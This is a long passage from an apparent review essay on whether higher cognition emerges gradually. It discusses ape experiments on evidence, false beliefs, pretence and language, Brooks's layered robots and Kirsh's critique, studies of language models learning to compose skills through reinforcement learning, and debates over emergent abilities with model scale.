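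That holds for the coffee but not necessarily for the stone. Suppose there are eight boxes, and four contain food. One box with food and one without it contain a stone. A box rattles if it contains food, a stone or both. Five boxes rattle, and four of those have food, so a rattle makes food 80 per cent likely. Only two boxes contain a stone, and one of these has food, so finding a stone lowers the probability to 50 per cent. A leaf makes no noise, so finding one leaves the probability at 80 per cent. An animal that understood what makes boxes rattle could judge all of this correctly by thinking about food, stones and noises, without thinking about its own beliefs or its reasons for them.

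The fifth experiment therefore shows that chimpanzees do more than add up clues, but it does not establish that they reflect. They may reason about the causes of what they hear and see. Christopher Krupenye, another researcher in the field, accepts that chimpanzees reflect to some extent but is agnostic about the content of that reflection, as he told Scientific American for *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. It is unclear how a chimpanzee without language could represent a thought such as "I hear rattling, so there is probably an apple in the box".

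A better test would use a source that is unreliable in general. Blakey and colleagues had two people indicate where a reward was, first by one kind of action and then by others, such as crouching or making a sound. One was always right and the other only half the time. Anyone who realised that the second person was unreliable should have distrusted her as soon as she used a new action. The 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs in the study were as willing to follow her as to follow the reliable person. Four- and five-year-olds have passed a different, verbal test of discredited evidence. Chimpanzees would be good candidates for the wordless version, because their success would be much harder to explain by what they know about stones and noises.

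### Disagreeing with another chimpanzee

Schleihauf and her colleagues think discussion sets human rationality apart. A 2026 conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, describes three studies that appear to match the first, second and fifth experiments, and a new one on disagreement. In the new study, 22 chimpanzees chose a box with or without evidence, then watched a competitor choose the other box. The chimpanzees could see whether the competitor had evidence but not what it was. They changed their minds more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round.

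That result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), and the comparison changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and its competitor's. A chimpanzee that was guessing might switch more readily regardless of what its competitor knew. To show that the competitor's evidence mattered, the researchers would have to compare trials in which only that evidence changed. Engelmann told Krywko that the chimpanzees followed another chimpanzee's decision only when the other had better evidence, which would support that conclusion if a full report confirms it.

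A second version of the experiment with lenses suggests the opposite. A partner saw what was in the boxes and pointed to the one it thought held the larger reward. Children of both ages tended to check again if the partner disagreed with them, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Perhaps chimpanzees pay more attention to a competitor's choice than to a partner's pointing. Either way, they are far from asking each other for reasons. If reflection starts with other people's questions, as Vygotsky's account suggests, this difference between children and chimpanzees could matter more than any difference in how well they weigh clues on their own.

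### What others see and know

The evidence that apes understand what others see is fairly strong. In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one and placed some of the food behind a barrier. The low-ranking animal went more often for the food its rival could not see. Wild chimpanzees in Uganda also give more alarm calls about a snake when others in the group have not seen it. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* counts such behaviour as evidence that chimpanzees are aware of each other's visual perspectives.

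Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported a similar result in 2025. Three bonobos watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups while their human partner sat opposite, sometimes in full view of the hiding place and sometimes behind a screen. The partner then waited before reaching for a cup. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when he had not seen where the treat was. They only got the treat if he found it, so they were probably pointing to ask for food and not, as human babies do, to share information for its own sake.

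Critics can explain all these results by supposing that apes learn rules about behaviour. A bonobo that has spent years with people could learn that someone behind a screen tends to pick the wrong cup unless the bonobo points, without having any idea what that person knows. Penn and colleagues make this kind of objection to most studies of ape social cognition. It is hard to refute because an elaborate enough set of rules can imitate any understanding of minds. But every new situation that apes handle well requires more rules, and at some point it is simpler to suppose that apes have some grasp of what others have seen.

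### False beliefs

For a long time, apes seemed not to understand false beliefs. In 2008 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues had chimpanzees and six-year-olds play a competitive game. Both considered whether their opponent had seen where a reward went, but only the children considered whether the opponent was mistaken about where it was.

In 2016 Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a test that didn't require apes to make a choice. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in an ape costume hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. While the man was away fetching a stick, the attacker moved to the other haystack and then ran off. When the man came back, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen his attacker. In a second experiment, which used a stolen stone and two boxes,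 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man had last seen the stone. Only the second result is statistically significant on its own.

If Heyes is right that a simpler process guides the apes' eyes, they should look towards the same place when moving shapes replace the actors. The researchers made this change, and the apes no longer looked there. The apes might instead have known a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. In 2019 Kano and colleagues let some apes play with an opaque barrier, and others with one that looked the same from a distance but was transparent close up. All of them then watched a film in which an actor stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Only the apes that had played with the opaque barrier tended to expect him to search in the old place. Since both groups saw the same film, the difference must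 have come from whether they had been able to see through the barrier themselves.

That is good evidence that apes use their own experience to work out what someone else can see. It is weaker evidence that they represent what that person believes, because they might keep track of where the person last saw the object without understanding that he thinks it is still there. In 2017 David Buttelmann and colleagues found that apes' actions, and not just where they looked, differed depending on whether the person they were helping with a box was mistaken or well informed. But those apes could have been responding only to whether the person had seen the object moved, without representing what he believed.

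The method used in the 2016 study is also in some doubt. The study adapted a test that Victoria Southgate and colleagues had used with two-year-olds in 2007. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues, including Southgate, could not replicate the original result in two laboratories. The ape results may still be right, and the 2019 experiment supports them. However, the main ape studies tested few apes and came from overlapping groups of researchers. Until other laboratories get similar results, there isn't enough evidence to be very confident that apes understand false beliefs, even implicitly.

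### Imaginary juice and grapes

Understanding a false belief and pretending both require representing a situation other than the real one. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) called such a thought a secondary representation and tested whether Kanzi could have one.

Kanzi first learned to point to whichever of two bottles contained juice, and made no mistakes in 18 trials. An experimenter then pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, pretended to pour the juice from one cup back into the jug, and asked where the juice was. ČT24's *Nové poznatky o lidoopech narušují představu o výjimečnosti lidské mysli* reports that Kanzi pointed to the other cup in 34 of 50 trials. Guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. Nobody rewarded him in these trials or told him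 whether he was right, so he could not have learned the answer during the test.

He might have thought the cup really contained juice, so the researchers let him choose between a cup of real juice and one into which the experimenter had only pretended to pour some. He took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. A third experiment repeated the first with an imaginary grape, and he was right 68.9 per cent of the time.

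Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist at the University of St Andrews, proposes a simpler explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them. Faced with two cups that looked empty, he may have ruled out the one that the experimenter had tipped and chosen the other in case it held something he could not see. His choice of real juice is consistent with this explanation, since anyone would prefer juice they can see to juice that might be there. An experimenter could test the explanation by pretending to fill only one of two cups and tipping neither. An animal that chooses by elimination would then have no cup to rule out, although it might still choose the one that the experimenter had just handled.

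Even if Kanzi did imagine the juice, he was following a game that somebody else had started. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the Harvard psychologist Paul Harris says it would be a big leap to compare this with two-year-olds, who routinely invent their own pretence, such as drinking from empty cups. There are anecdotes of apes doing something similar. Young wild chimpanzees sometimes seem to treat sticks as dolls, and one captive bonobo "ate" blueberries from a photograph. Observers cannot tell from such episodes whether the ape was pretending or mistaken.

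Kanzi died in 2025, and no other bonobo has had quite his upbringing. One animal is enough to show what a bonobo brain can do under favourable conditions, but not what bonobos usually do. There was never any juice in the cup, so if the result stands, it also counts against the idea that simple minds can respond only to what is present.

### Where language-trained apes stop

The clearest remaining limits are in language. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky about 125 signs. Nim often produced several signs in a row, which at first looked like the beginning of grammar. But between the ages of about two and four, his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs long, while children's sentences grow rapidly at a similar stage. His longest utterance, of 16 signs, only repeated the signs for "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various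 orders. When Terrace studied the films, he found that Nim had copied many of his signs from what his teachers had just signed.

Nim had dozens of teachers and learned many of his signs in a bare classroom, which is not a typical upbringing for a child. In 2013 Charles Yang therefore examined how varied Nim's sign combinations were, rather than how much he signed. A child who has a rule for joining "a" or "the" to a noun will use both words with many nouns, and Yang found that young children's combinations are about as varied as such a rule would produce. Nim's were less varied than a rule would produce, as one would expect if he had memorised many of them.

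Kanzi had a much richer upbringing and understood far more than he produced, but only about a tenth of his utterances combined two or more symbols or gestures. He could respond to requests that had one clause inside another, such as a request to get the tomato that was in the microwave. But he could have got this right by noticing the words "tomato" and "microwave" and fetching the one from the other, so it is hard to judge how well he understood embedded structure. Researchers have not recorded any ape that regularly puts one clause inside another in its own utterances.

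In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos join two calls in ways that let one modify the meaning of the other, which many linguists had thought unique to humans. But these are pairs of calls, and there is no evidence that bonobos can put a pair inside a larger structure and then extend that structure further.

Apes' short utterances could come from limited memory, an inability to handle nested relations, or having little they want to say. Nim, for example, mostly signed for food and play. If memory is the problem, apes should be able to handle nested relations in very short sequences but fail as the sequences get longer. If they can't handle nested relations at all, they should fail even on short sequences once they can't use the order or familiarity of the signs as a guide.

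### Results that would count against each view

According to the capacity version of the gradual view, information capacity limits abstraction. If so, the six baboons that learned to match pairs should have had better memories than the 23 that did not.

A single well-controlled success could damage Penn and colleagues' claim. A chimpanzee that learned to match identical shapes and then, without further training, matched identical sounds or actions would have applied the relation beyond its training material. So would one that used a scale model correctly when the hiding places moved on every trial. Success by several apes on Sarah's analogy of the padlock and the can, using unfamiliar objects, would be stronger evidence because those relations have distinct roles. Chimpanzees' success with discredited evidence does not refute the claim, since an animal that knows what stones sound like could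 succeed without reasoning about anything unobservable.

The strongest evidence against the view that language and culture build the higher faculties would be apes raised by their own mothers, with no symbols and little human contact, passing tests that human-raised apes find hard. On Heyes's account, an ape should not understand false beliefs at all, because it has never had a conversation about them. The looking studies are therefore already weak evidence against her account. The evidence would be much stronger if apes passed a test that required them to act on someone's false belief, and simpler explanations failed. Tomasello allows apes more understanding of minds, but his account would be challenged if apes pointed things out to each other just to share their interest in them. Kanzi's success with pretend juice is only slight evidence against either theory, since he grew up among people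 who talked to him.

The transformative view is harder to test because Boyle's arguments do not depend on how well anyone performs. Blakey and colleagues think that evidence of reflective responses developing from unreflective ones would challenge a sharp division between two kinds of mind. Boyle could reply that a child's unreflective responses were human from the start, but he could not say this of a chimpanzee that learned to distrust an unreliable informant after being misled several times. The moderate version, in which reason mainly directs attention, is easier to test. If it is right, apes should rarely doubt their first impression of something and inspect it again, but the apes that peeked into the boxes with lenses seem to have done so.

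## Whether simple skills combine without further help: robots and language models

With machines, unlike with apes, engineers can test whether separate skills begin to work together or need something more. They built or trained each skill, so they know which ones the machine has.

### Robots built in layers

The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot of the 1970s, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. After every metre it stopped for ten to fifteen minutes while a computer updated its map and planned the next move. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the map and the plan were the problem. Insects get about with tiny brains, so he set out to build robots that responded directly to what they sensed.

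In the mid-1980s he built Allen, a robot with a ring of sonar sensors. He gave it three layers of control, one at a time:

1. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things. Every nearby object counted as a push away from it, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined pushes.
2. The second layer made the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a random direction, added the pushes, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command.
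3. The third layer picked a distant spot to head for. This direction replaced the random one, but the pushes still counted, so the robot steered round obstacles on its way.

Each layer consisted of simple modules that sent each other short messages along wires. A higher layer overrode a lower one through extra wires, which either replaced a message going into a module or blocked one coming out. The lower layer kept running unchanged, much as the additive view supposes an animal mind does beneath human reason. If a higher layer broke down, the robot could still avoid obstacles.

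Skills could also work together without a direct connection between them. Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT, although no part of it represented the whole task. The modules that drove Herbert up to a can sent no message to the arm, which started reaching whenever the wheels stopped turning.

Brooks expected this approach to go beyond insects. He pointed out that life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects but less than half a billion to get from insects to humans, and that people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings. In his view, engineers who had solved the harder problem of moving and reacting could expect to reach higher intelligence by adding layers.

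The dates support this only weakly. A step that is quick once it begins can still be very unlikely to begin, and only one of all the species that move and react has learned to do mathematics.

### Kirsh's case for concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. He takes Brooks to hold that perhaps 97 per cent of what people do requires no concepts, and he grants that such behaviour can be quite sophisticated. For example, a person doing a jigsaw needs sharp eyes but hardly any forethought, because a piece that fits now will never block another piece later. If several pieces look right, trying one shows which detail matters.

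Kirsh defines having a concept as being able to find what stays the same across different situations and to treat it as something that can combine with other concepts. Someone with the concept of red can think that apples are red, that paint could be red, and that the grey car outside would look better red. A vision system that detects edges has no concept of an edge, because it can use the result only at that stage of processing. Kirsh's definition is close to what Adler and Penn mean by abstraction. He says that chimpanzees certainly have concepts in this sense and praying mantises certainly do not, though he cites no experiments on either.

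He then argues that action, perception, learning and control either need concepts or become much easier with them. Reacting to what is present works only if the surroundings contain enough cues and no mistake is irreversible. Someone making tea for guests has to remember how many are coming, check that there are enough cups, and load the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. They can't learn any of this by looking at the kettle. People also act on advice. If a woman hears that a friend has broken his legs, she will look out for somebody on crutches, even though she has never seen him on them.

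The argument about perception is less successful. A robot that lifts both textbooks and paper cups needs a different grip for each, and a table listing the right grip for every shape, weight and surface would be enormous. Kirsh concludes that the robot must work out general properties such as an object's centre of mass. But he admits that these are not concepts, so the example supports only richer perception. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported another approach, a neural network that learned to grasp unfamiliar objects from about 800,000 practice attempts by robot arms. Nobody had programmed it to calculate a centre of mass, although it may have learned something equivalent.

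Concepts help learning because they reveal similarities that details hide. If a robot finds drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curve, its skill is no use for coffee cups. A robot that represented both as things of a certain width with a graspable side could carry its skill over from cans to cups.

As for control, Kirsh imagines a household robot that opens the refrigerator and takes whatever satisfies its strongest need. It could not skip a dull breakfast for the sake of a five-course lunch. It would also recover poorly from failure. A radio repairman whose usual fixes don't work can reason about what is wrong with the set, but a layered robot can only fall back on simpler behaviour. A designer could in principle wire in the right response to every possible failure, but she would need her own concepts to work them out. The same difficulty arose with the NAND circuit, where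 an engineer had to work out how to connect the gates.

Much of this argument rests on the difficulty of seeing how a robot could manage without concepts, which doesn't prove that it couldn't. Kirsh also shows why concepts are useful, but not how a creature could get them. He offers a different explanation of Brooks's dates. Once people had language, they could store what they learned and teach it to their children, and culture spreads much faster than genes do. If so, the higher faculties appeared quickly because people had found a new way to learn, not because the remaining steps were simple.

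### What became of the robots

Layering worked well for the jobs Brooks started with. His six-legged robot Genghis, built in 1989, walked over rough ground using 57 small modules and no central plan. Brooks also co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and later sold tens of millions of them. But people had to engineer each new layer, so even a robot with fifty layers would not have shown that the lower ones could give rise to the upper ones.

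In 1993 Brooks began work on a humanoid robot, Cog, without first building robots modelled on most of the simpler animals. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, and he and his students hoped it would develop by interacting with people, as a baby does. By the time the project ended in 2003, Cog could turn its eyes towards faces, reach for things, turn a crank, and find the boundaries of an object by poking it, but it had never learned to talk or reason.

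In 2001 Brooks himself asked in the journal *Nature* why robots and simulated creatures still fell so far short of living ones. He offered four possible explanations: the builders had a few settings wrong, the systems were too simple, computers were too slow, or everyone was missing some basic principle. People explain the limits of apes in much the same ways, and Cog's failure does not show which explanation is right.

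Other roboticists added planning back on top of the reactive layers. Connell did so himself in 1992, with a robot whose upper level used a map and symbols to switch simpler behaviours on and off.

Many of the most capable general-purpose robots in late 2026 run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce movements. An early one was RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Its developers took a model that had learned from images and text on the web and trained it further on records of robot arms at work. When somebody asked the robot to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur. It had combined a concept from the web with a movement from the robot records, but it learned no new movements from the web.

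Many newer robots have control systems with a slow part and a fast part. In Helix, which the company Figure announced in 2025, a large network interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Engineers often train walking and balance separately, by trial and error in simulation.

Brooks was right that quick, skilled movement does not need a detailed map or an explicit plan, but a useful household robot would also need concepts, as Kirsh argued. These robots got their concepts from human writing and pictures, not from their motor skills. So far, no robot has clearly developed concepts because somebody gave it more ways of sensing and moving, though few people have tried this while also giving the robot anything like a young ape's experience.

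### Teaching a language model to combine

Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can teach a model invented skills one at a time, check that it has mastered them, and then set problems that require several at once. They train models in two main ways. In *imitation*, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts of its own, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

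Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models without it often caught up with models trained with it if they had enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that the training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to show that it can also create new abilities in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

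The researchers used 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent duplicates, so that "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another repeats a string a given number of times. Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16, so the model could not guess what it did. The model, a version of Llama with eight billion adjustable parameters, first learned each function separately by imitation. The researchers then trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on the kind of combination that matters for premise 2, using nested problems in which the output of one function is the input of the next.

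| Further training | Correct with two functions | Correct with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of solutions to two-function problems | 15% | Below 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The test problems used functions that the further training had left out, so the model could not have memorised particular pairs. It also got about 15 per cent of four-function problems right, although it had never practised with more than two functions. On five-function problems, its lead over the copy without reinforcement learning grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite. The growing lead is good evidence that the model had gained an ability and not just become more reliable.

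The mistakes changed too. On three-function problems, copies of the model without reinforcement learning on pairs usually left out one of the functions or combined them incorrectly. The model with that training never left out a function, and most of its mistakes were errors in applying one.

This ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player reaches a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17 per cent of three-number problems, and one that had also practised combining string functions solved 35 per cent. A model that could combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. So a model needs the basic skills, but combining them is a further skill that it can use on different material.

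Some arrangements of skills are harder to learn than others, though. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked models as they learned Countdown and found that the models mastered balanced calculations, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. The models remained unreliable when most of the operations were on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)), but they solved some arrangements that had never appeared in training.

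### Single operations and sequences

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it is better to train a model on the parts of a task or on the whole. The paper distinguishes three levels of difficulty, which a *binary search tree* helps to explain. This tree stores numbers with smaller ones to the left of each branching point and larger ones to the right. Suppose a tree has 5 at the top and 3 below it on the left. To insert 4, we start at 5, go left to 3 because 4 is smaller than 5, and then go right because 4 is larger than 3.

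1. In a *single-skill chain*, the same operation happens again and again. To build a tree from 5, 3, 8 and 4, the model inserts each number into the tree that the previous step produced.
2. In a *multi-skill chain*, the operations vary. If the model now has to delete 3, the 4 below it must move up to fill the gap, and the next insertion has to start from the altered tree.
3. In a *branch-merge graph*, the model does separate pieces of work and later brings the results together. Inserting and deleting always form a chain, so the researchers used a different structure here, a *segment tree*, which summarises a list by splitting it into halves, summarising each half, and merging the summaries.

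Merging is harder than just picking the better of two answers. Suppose the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in the list −1, 4, 3, −2. The best run in the left half is 4, and the best in the right half is 3. But the best run in the whole list is 4, 3, which crosses the middle and adds up to 7. To find it, the model has to track the best run that touches the middle from each side, and keep the left-hand result while it works on the right.

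Two copies of a four-billion-parameter model were trained for the same number of steps, one only on single operations and the other only on sequences. The copy trained on single operations improved at those, but only slightly at single-skill chains and hardly at all at multi-skill chains. The copy trained on sequences improved at both sequences and single operations. The difference was greatest for segment trees. All the copies were already almost perfect at the individual operations, yet the accuracy of the copy trained only on those soon fell to nearly zero as the lists got longer. Training on whole segment trees helped a great deal, but that copy's accuracy also dropped sharply on longer lists.

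The comparison slightly favours sequences, because a problem with ten operations gives ten times as much practice as a problem with one. The extra practice might explain why sequence training improved the single operations, but it cannot explain the segment tree results, since the models had almost nothing left to learn about those operations.

To explain the asymmetry, the researchers prove that

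Pr(failure on a sequence) ≤ *C* × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations in practice problems. *C* measures how badly the practice matches the real sequences. It is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the number of times a situation comes up in an average sequence to its share of the practice problems. If a certain kind of deletion comes up once in every sequence but made up only one in 1,000 practice problems, *C* is at least 1,000. A model could then get 99.9 per cent of the practice problems right but fail every sequence because it gets every deletion of that kind wrong. Even with perfectly matched practice, *C* is normally at least the number of steps, because the chance of an error adds up over many steps.

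Tasks that branch pose a further problem because the model must sometimes choose between several next steps, and practice on single operations never involves such a choice. A model can therefore perform every operation perfectly and still fail the whole task. However, if a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that gets sequences right must also be getting their first steps right.

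Yuan and colleagues' results fit this asymmetry, since reinforcement learning on single functions taught their model almost nothing about nesting. Two studies of more ordinary mathematics had similar results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that practised two skills separately often got more than 69 per cent of problems right on each, but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Models that had practised chains of two scored between 10 and 29 percentage points higher on chains of three than models that had practised ordinary problems.

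### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce

This leaves open whether a model can start to combine skills without ever being shown how. Yuan and colleagues' model seemed to, because it practised on two-function problems without being given worked solutions. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found the opposite.

One experiment used arithmetic with only 11 numbers, in which counting starts again at 0 after 10, so that 7 + 5 makes 1. Each number also had a code name that changed from problem to problem. Some problems required the model to carry out a series of steps, and others required it to work back from a result to an unknown starting number. A small model first learned both kinds by imitating worked solutions. It then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, each using the answer to the one before. The model improved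 substantially at the longer chains if the worked solutions had included some chains of two. Otherwise it did not improve at all, although it could solve each kind of problem separately.

Another of their experiments suggests that reinforcement learning often selects from what a model can already do. Some copies learned only to reason forwards from the start of a problem, and some only backwards from the end. After reinforcement learning, these got 58 and 51 per cent of harder problems right, respectively. A copy that had learned both methods got 96 per cent, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem.

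*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for both results. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it can do nothing until an attempt succeeds. Success therefore depends on whether a model that knows the parts ever finds a complete solution by chance.

Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 48215 becomes either 82154 or 78215. All three models did each operation almost perfectly. None of them solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Some copies then saw 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. The table gives the percentage of mixed problems that each model got right before and after reinforcement learning:

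| Worked examples of mixed sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| 300 | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

Gemma improved without any examples. Qu checked the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those few lucky successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work.

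This probably explains why the earlier studies disagree. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so there were correct answers to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model and started with chains of three or more, which it may never have solved. They did not report how often it succeeded by chance, so this explanation remains a guess. An easy test would be to let their model practise on chains of two first, without worked solutions.

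One of Qu's results complicates the idea that parts must be learned before wholes. Some copies had learned only to move the first digit, and then saw 300 mixed sequences. Before reinforcement learning, they almost always failed when Qu asked them just to add 3. Afterwards, they got between 17 and 40 per cent of mixed problems right, which require both operations. They had apparently learned to add 3 as part of a sequence before they could do it alone.

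### Where the first combinations come from

Yuan and colleagues' model was trained on a vast amount of text and computer code before it learned the string functions. Much of that text consists of steps that build on earlier steps, so the model's first successes at combining the functions may have come from that training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid it by training a small model from scratch on only invented symbols.

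The model learned rules for replacing a group of letters by a single letter, such as *ae* by *c* and *bc* by *a*, and for doing the reverse. Its training data consisted of random series of such moves. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, giving it long strings and rewarding it whenever it reduced one to the correct letter. They also limited how much it could write, so it could not solve the harder problems by making every replacement separately. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 attempts, because it had begun to take shortcuts, such as combining the two rules above to replace *bae* directly by *a*. It had never seen a shortcut before, and it reused the ones it found. A mind gains in the same way when it treats several symbols as one unit, as Rule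 and Piantadosi argued.

Shortcuts became common when the random series in the model's earlier training often had replacements that shorten a string one after another. When the training included about as many of these replacements, but more of them occurred on their own, the model found few shortcuts. So the model needed examples of one step leading to another, but it did not need a teacher, because the series were random.

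The researchers repeated the main experiment with a pretrained language model that simplified logical circuits. This model also learned shortcuts, and it correctly used one that it had never seen and that training had never required. The shortcut replaces "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which works because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always off. The model used it in seven of the nine circuits where it applied.

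Skills can also combine when something outside the model does part of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, put a language model inside a program that stores a long text and lets the model write code to divide it up. The code sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and collects the answers, so each copy gets a short, familiar problem however long the whole task is. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system did well on tasks between 2 and 64 times as long, while the same model without the program improved less. Training on sorting questions into categories also helped it sort spam. People get similar help from pencil and paper, or from colleagues who each do part of a job.

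### Must combining itself be learned?

Small models usually cannot combine skills they have only mastered separately, but practice with combinations usually enables them to. Even so, combining skills does not seem to require a new power of the sort that Penn and colleagues propose. The model with the invented symbols learned to combine skills through prediction and reward, the same methods that researchers use to teach models everything else. It first needed a stream of experience in which steps followed one another.

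Penn and colleagues could reply that engineers had designed the network with a suitable structure from the start, and that training only taught it to use that structure. Nobody has shown that an ape's brain has an equivalent. Replacing letters is also very different from weighing one's reasons, so these experiments do not refute premise 2. But they show that prediction and reward can turn simple operations into procedures that the learner never saw, even without human writing to learn from.

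These results also weaken the inference from apes. The chimpanzees that failed to work out van Leeuwen's peanut machine could presumably make each movement it required, and some learned to use it once a trained companion could. Two of Qu's three models failed similarly until they saw some complete examples, while the third, which had a few lucky successes, improved without them. An ape that has all the parts of a skill but never combines them may be unable to, or it may just never have been rewarded for combining them by accident.

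## Whether growth alone brings new abilities, in machines and in evolution

The researchers who taught models to combine skills changed what the models practised but not their size. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory is about size, and predicts that a modest increase in capacity, with no new mechanism, will sometimes produce a new kind of ability. Language models look ideal for testing this, because companies have built much the same design at very different sizes. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI made available ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

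### Abilities that seem to appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an *emergent ability* as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph of scores against model size, the scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise steeply. They wrote that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

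Three-digit addition is a typical case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Some ways of using a model also worked only at larger sizes. Asking for intermediate steps before the answer helped with mathematical word problems only in models of around 100 billion parameters. In a series of Anthropic models, asking a model whether its own proposed answer was true became the better way to tell which answers were right only in the largest, at 52 billion parameters. This ability to assess its own answers is at least related to reflective judgement.

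One of their examples shows why we should be careful about drawing conclusions from the failures of apes. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was at fault. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later built PaLM, which kept the general design but had 540 billion parameters, and it did better than chance. GPT-3's developers had inferred from its failure that a mechanism was missing, as Penn and colleagues do with apes, but greater scale was enough.

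However, Wei and colleagues point out that a model trained on better data may acquire an ability at a smaller size. LLaMA-13B, trained on more and better-filtered text, later beat GPT-3 on a broad set of exam questions despite having about a thirteenth as many parameters.

### When ten steps all have to be right

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step does not affect the others, it solves the whole problem with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

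| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step problem rises from 0.80 to 0.99, it becomes about a quarter better at the steps but more than eight times as likely to solve the whole problem. At lower accuracies, improvement on the steps does not show up in the score. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step solves about one problem in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a test of a hundred problems and seem to lack the ability completely.

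Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes are not really independent, but the formula matched GPT-3's arithmetic fairly well. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on longer sums jumped as the models got larger. The same outputs improved smoothly when they instead counted how many *tokens* would have to change to correct each answer. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Testing the models on many more sums also showed that even the smallest model did slightly better than chance.

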